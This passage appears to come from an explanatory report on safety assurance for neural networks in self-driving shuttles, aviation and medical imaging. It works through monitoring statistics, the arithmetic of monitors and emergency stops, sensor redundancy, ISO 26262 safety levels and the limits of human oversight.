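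The FDA has also asked industry how to monitor devices in use, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*. Monitoring can be slow to reveal a decline in performance. Suppose a network used to detect 90% of pneumonia cases and now detects 80%. To have an 80% chance of noticing the decline, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a hospital needs about 69 confirmed cases. At two cases a week, collecting them would take eight months, during which the network would miss about seven more patients than it would have before. The hospital would also have to confirm cases without relying on the network, because otherwise it would not count those the network missed.

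### How safeguards lower the robustness a network needs

The shuttle bus can show how much a safeguard helps. Let p be the share of pedestrians that the network misses, c the share of those misses that a monitor notices, and f the share of noticed misses in which the emergency stop fails. The share of pedestrians in danger is then

p × (1 − c + c × f)

Suppose the authority allows 1 dangerous miss per million pedestrians, the monitor detects 99% of the network's misses, and the emergency stop fails 1 time in 100. The part in brackets is then 0.01 + 0.0099, or about 0.02, so the network may miss 1 pedestrian in 20,000. This is 50 times the rate allowed without the safeguards. By the 3/n rule, the test of the network needs 60,000 pedestrians instead of 3 million.

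But the company now has to test the monitor too. To show that the monitor fails to detect at most 1% of the network's misses, testers need a sample of 300 misses, all of which it detects. A network that misses 1 pedestrian in 20,000 would have to encounter 6 million pedestrians to produce that sample, twice as many pedestrians as the direct test requires. The monitor therefore reduces testing only if engineers can provoke misses artificially and it responds to those as it does to real ones.

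Under EASA's 2024 guidance, a system should monitor whether its inputs lie within the domain of use and its outputs stay within expected limits, and it should measure its own confidence. An input check can catch snow if the designers excluded snow from that domain. It is less likely to catch a sticker on another vehicle, because the rest of the scene looks normal. A confidence measure can also fail, because a network may be highly confident in a wrong answer. Many published detectors of adversarial examples failed once attackers took the detector into account, so monitors also need testing against adaptive attacks.

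A second sensor can also reduce the demands on the network. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian in 1 case in a million. If the radar also fails in one in 20 of the camera's misses, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, they will both miss 1 pedestrian in 20,000. Butler and Finelli's warning about programs that fail together applies to sensors too, so testers should run the sensors together in the worst conditions.

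In the car industry, ISO 26262, the main standard for hazards caused by faults, rates each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily a driver could prevent harm. Together, these ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. For a potentially fatal hazard in a common situation, the level is D if fewer than 90% of drivers could prevent harm, C if at least 90% but fewer than 99% could, and B if at least 99% could. Pavlitska and colleagues give misclassified adversarial inputs the worst rating for control because a fully driverless car has no driver to take over. They rate false obstacles as easier to control because a driver may be able to take over again.

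A driver can help only if there is enough time. At 100 km/h, a car travels 139 metres in the five seconds a distracted driver might need to respond. People can also come to trust a system too much. EASA warned in its September 2026 paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the human role has to be workable. A doctor who sees the network's answer before reading a scan is also a weaker check than one who reads the scan first.

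If a neural network fails, a bus can usually stop and a doctor can read the scan without it, but an aircraft has to keep flying and needs a fallback that can do the network's job. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American report, studied safeguards that supervise a network during flight. It still concluded that aviation needs new standards and certification processes for AI.

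### Did the lack of a common test keep networks out?

The lack of an accepted method has kept neural networks out of the most critical functions in aviation. A common robustness test would only partly solve this, because no practical test can show that a camera-based network meets the failure target for level A. Companies would still need a fallback or a proof for those functions. For less critical functions, the joint standard may soon provide an accepted method.

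In road transport and medicine, companies have put networks into use without a standard robustness test. This may have raised their costs, because each one had to build its own safety argument or find a suitable older product to compare with its own. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* likewise argues that harmonised standards let companies rely on shared methods instead of "bespoke arguments". A small company may have to give up if it cannot pay for the years of supervised driving and the team of safety engineers that a large company such as Waymo can afford. How much a common test would save is still unknown.

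The risk that weakly tested systems come into use is more serious in medicine than the taxi data suggest it is on the road. Crashes are visible and are recorded by insurers and the police, but a case of pneumonia that a network misses at a new hospital goes unrecorded unless somebody checks the diagnosis later. A shared test on scans from hospitals outside the training data would be most useful in medicine, because it could reveal the weakness before any patient depended on the network.
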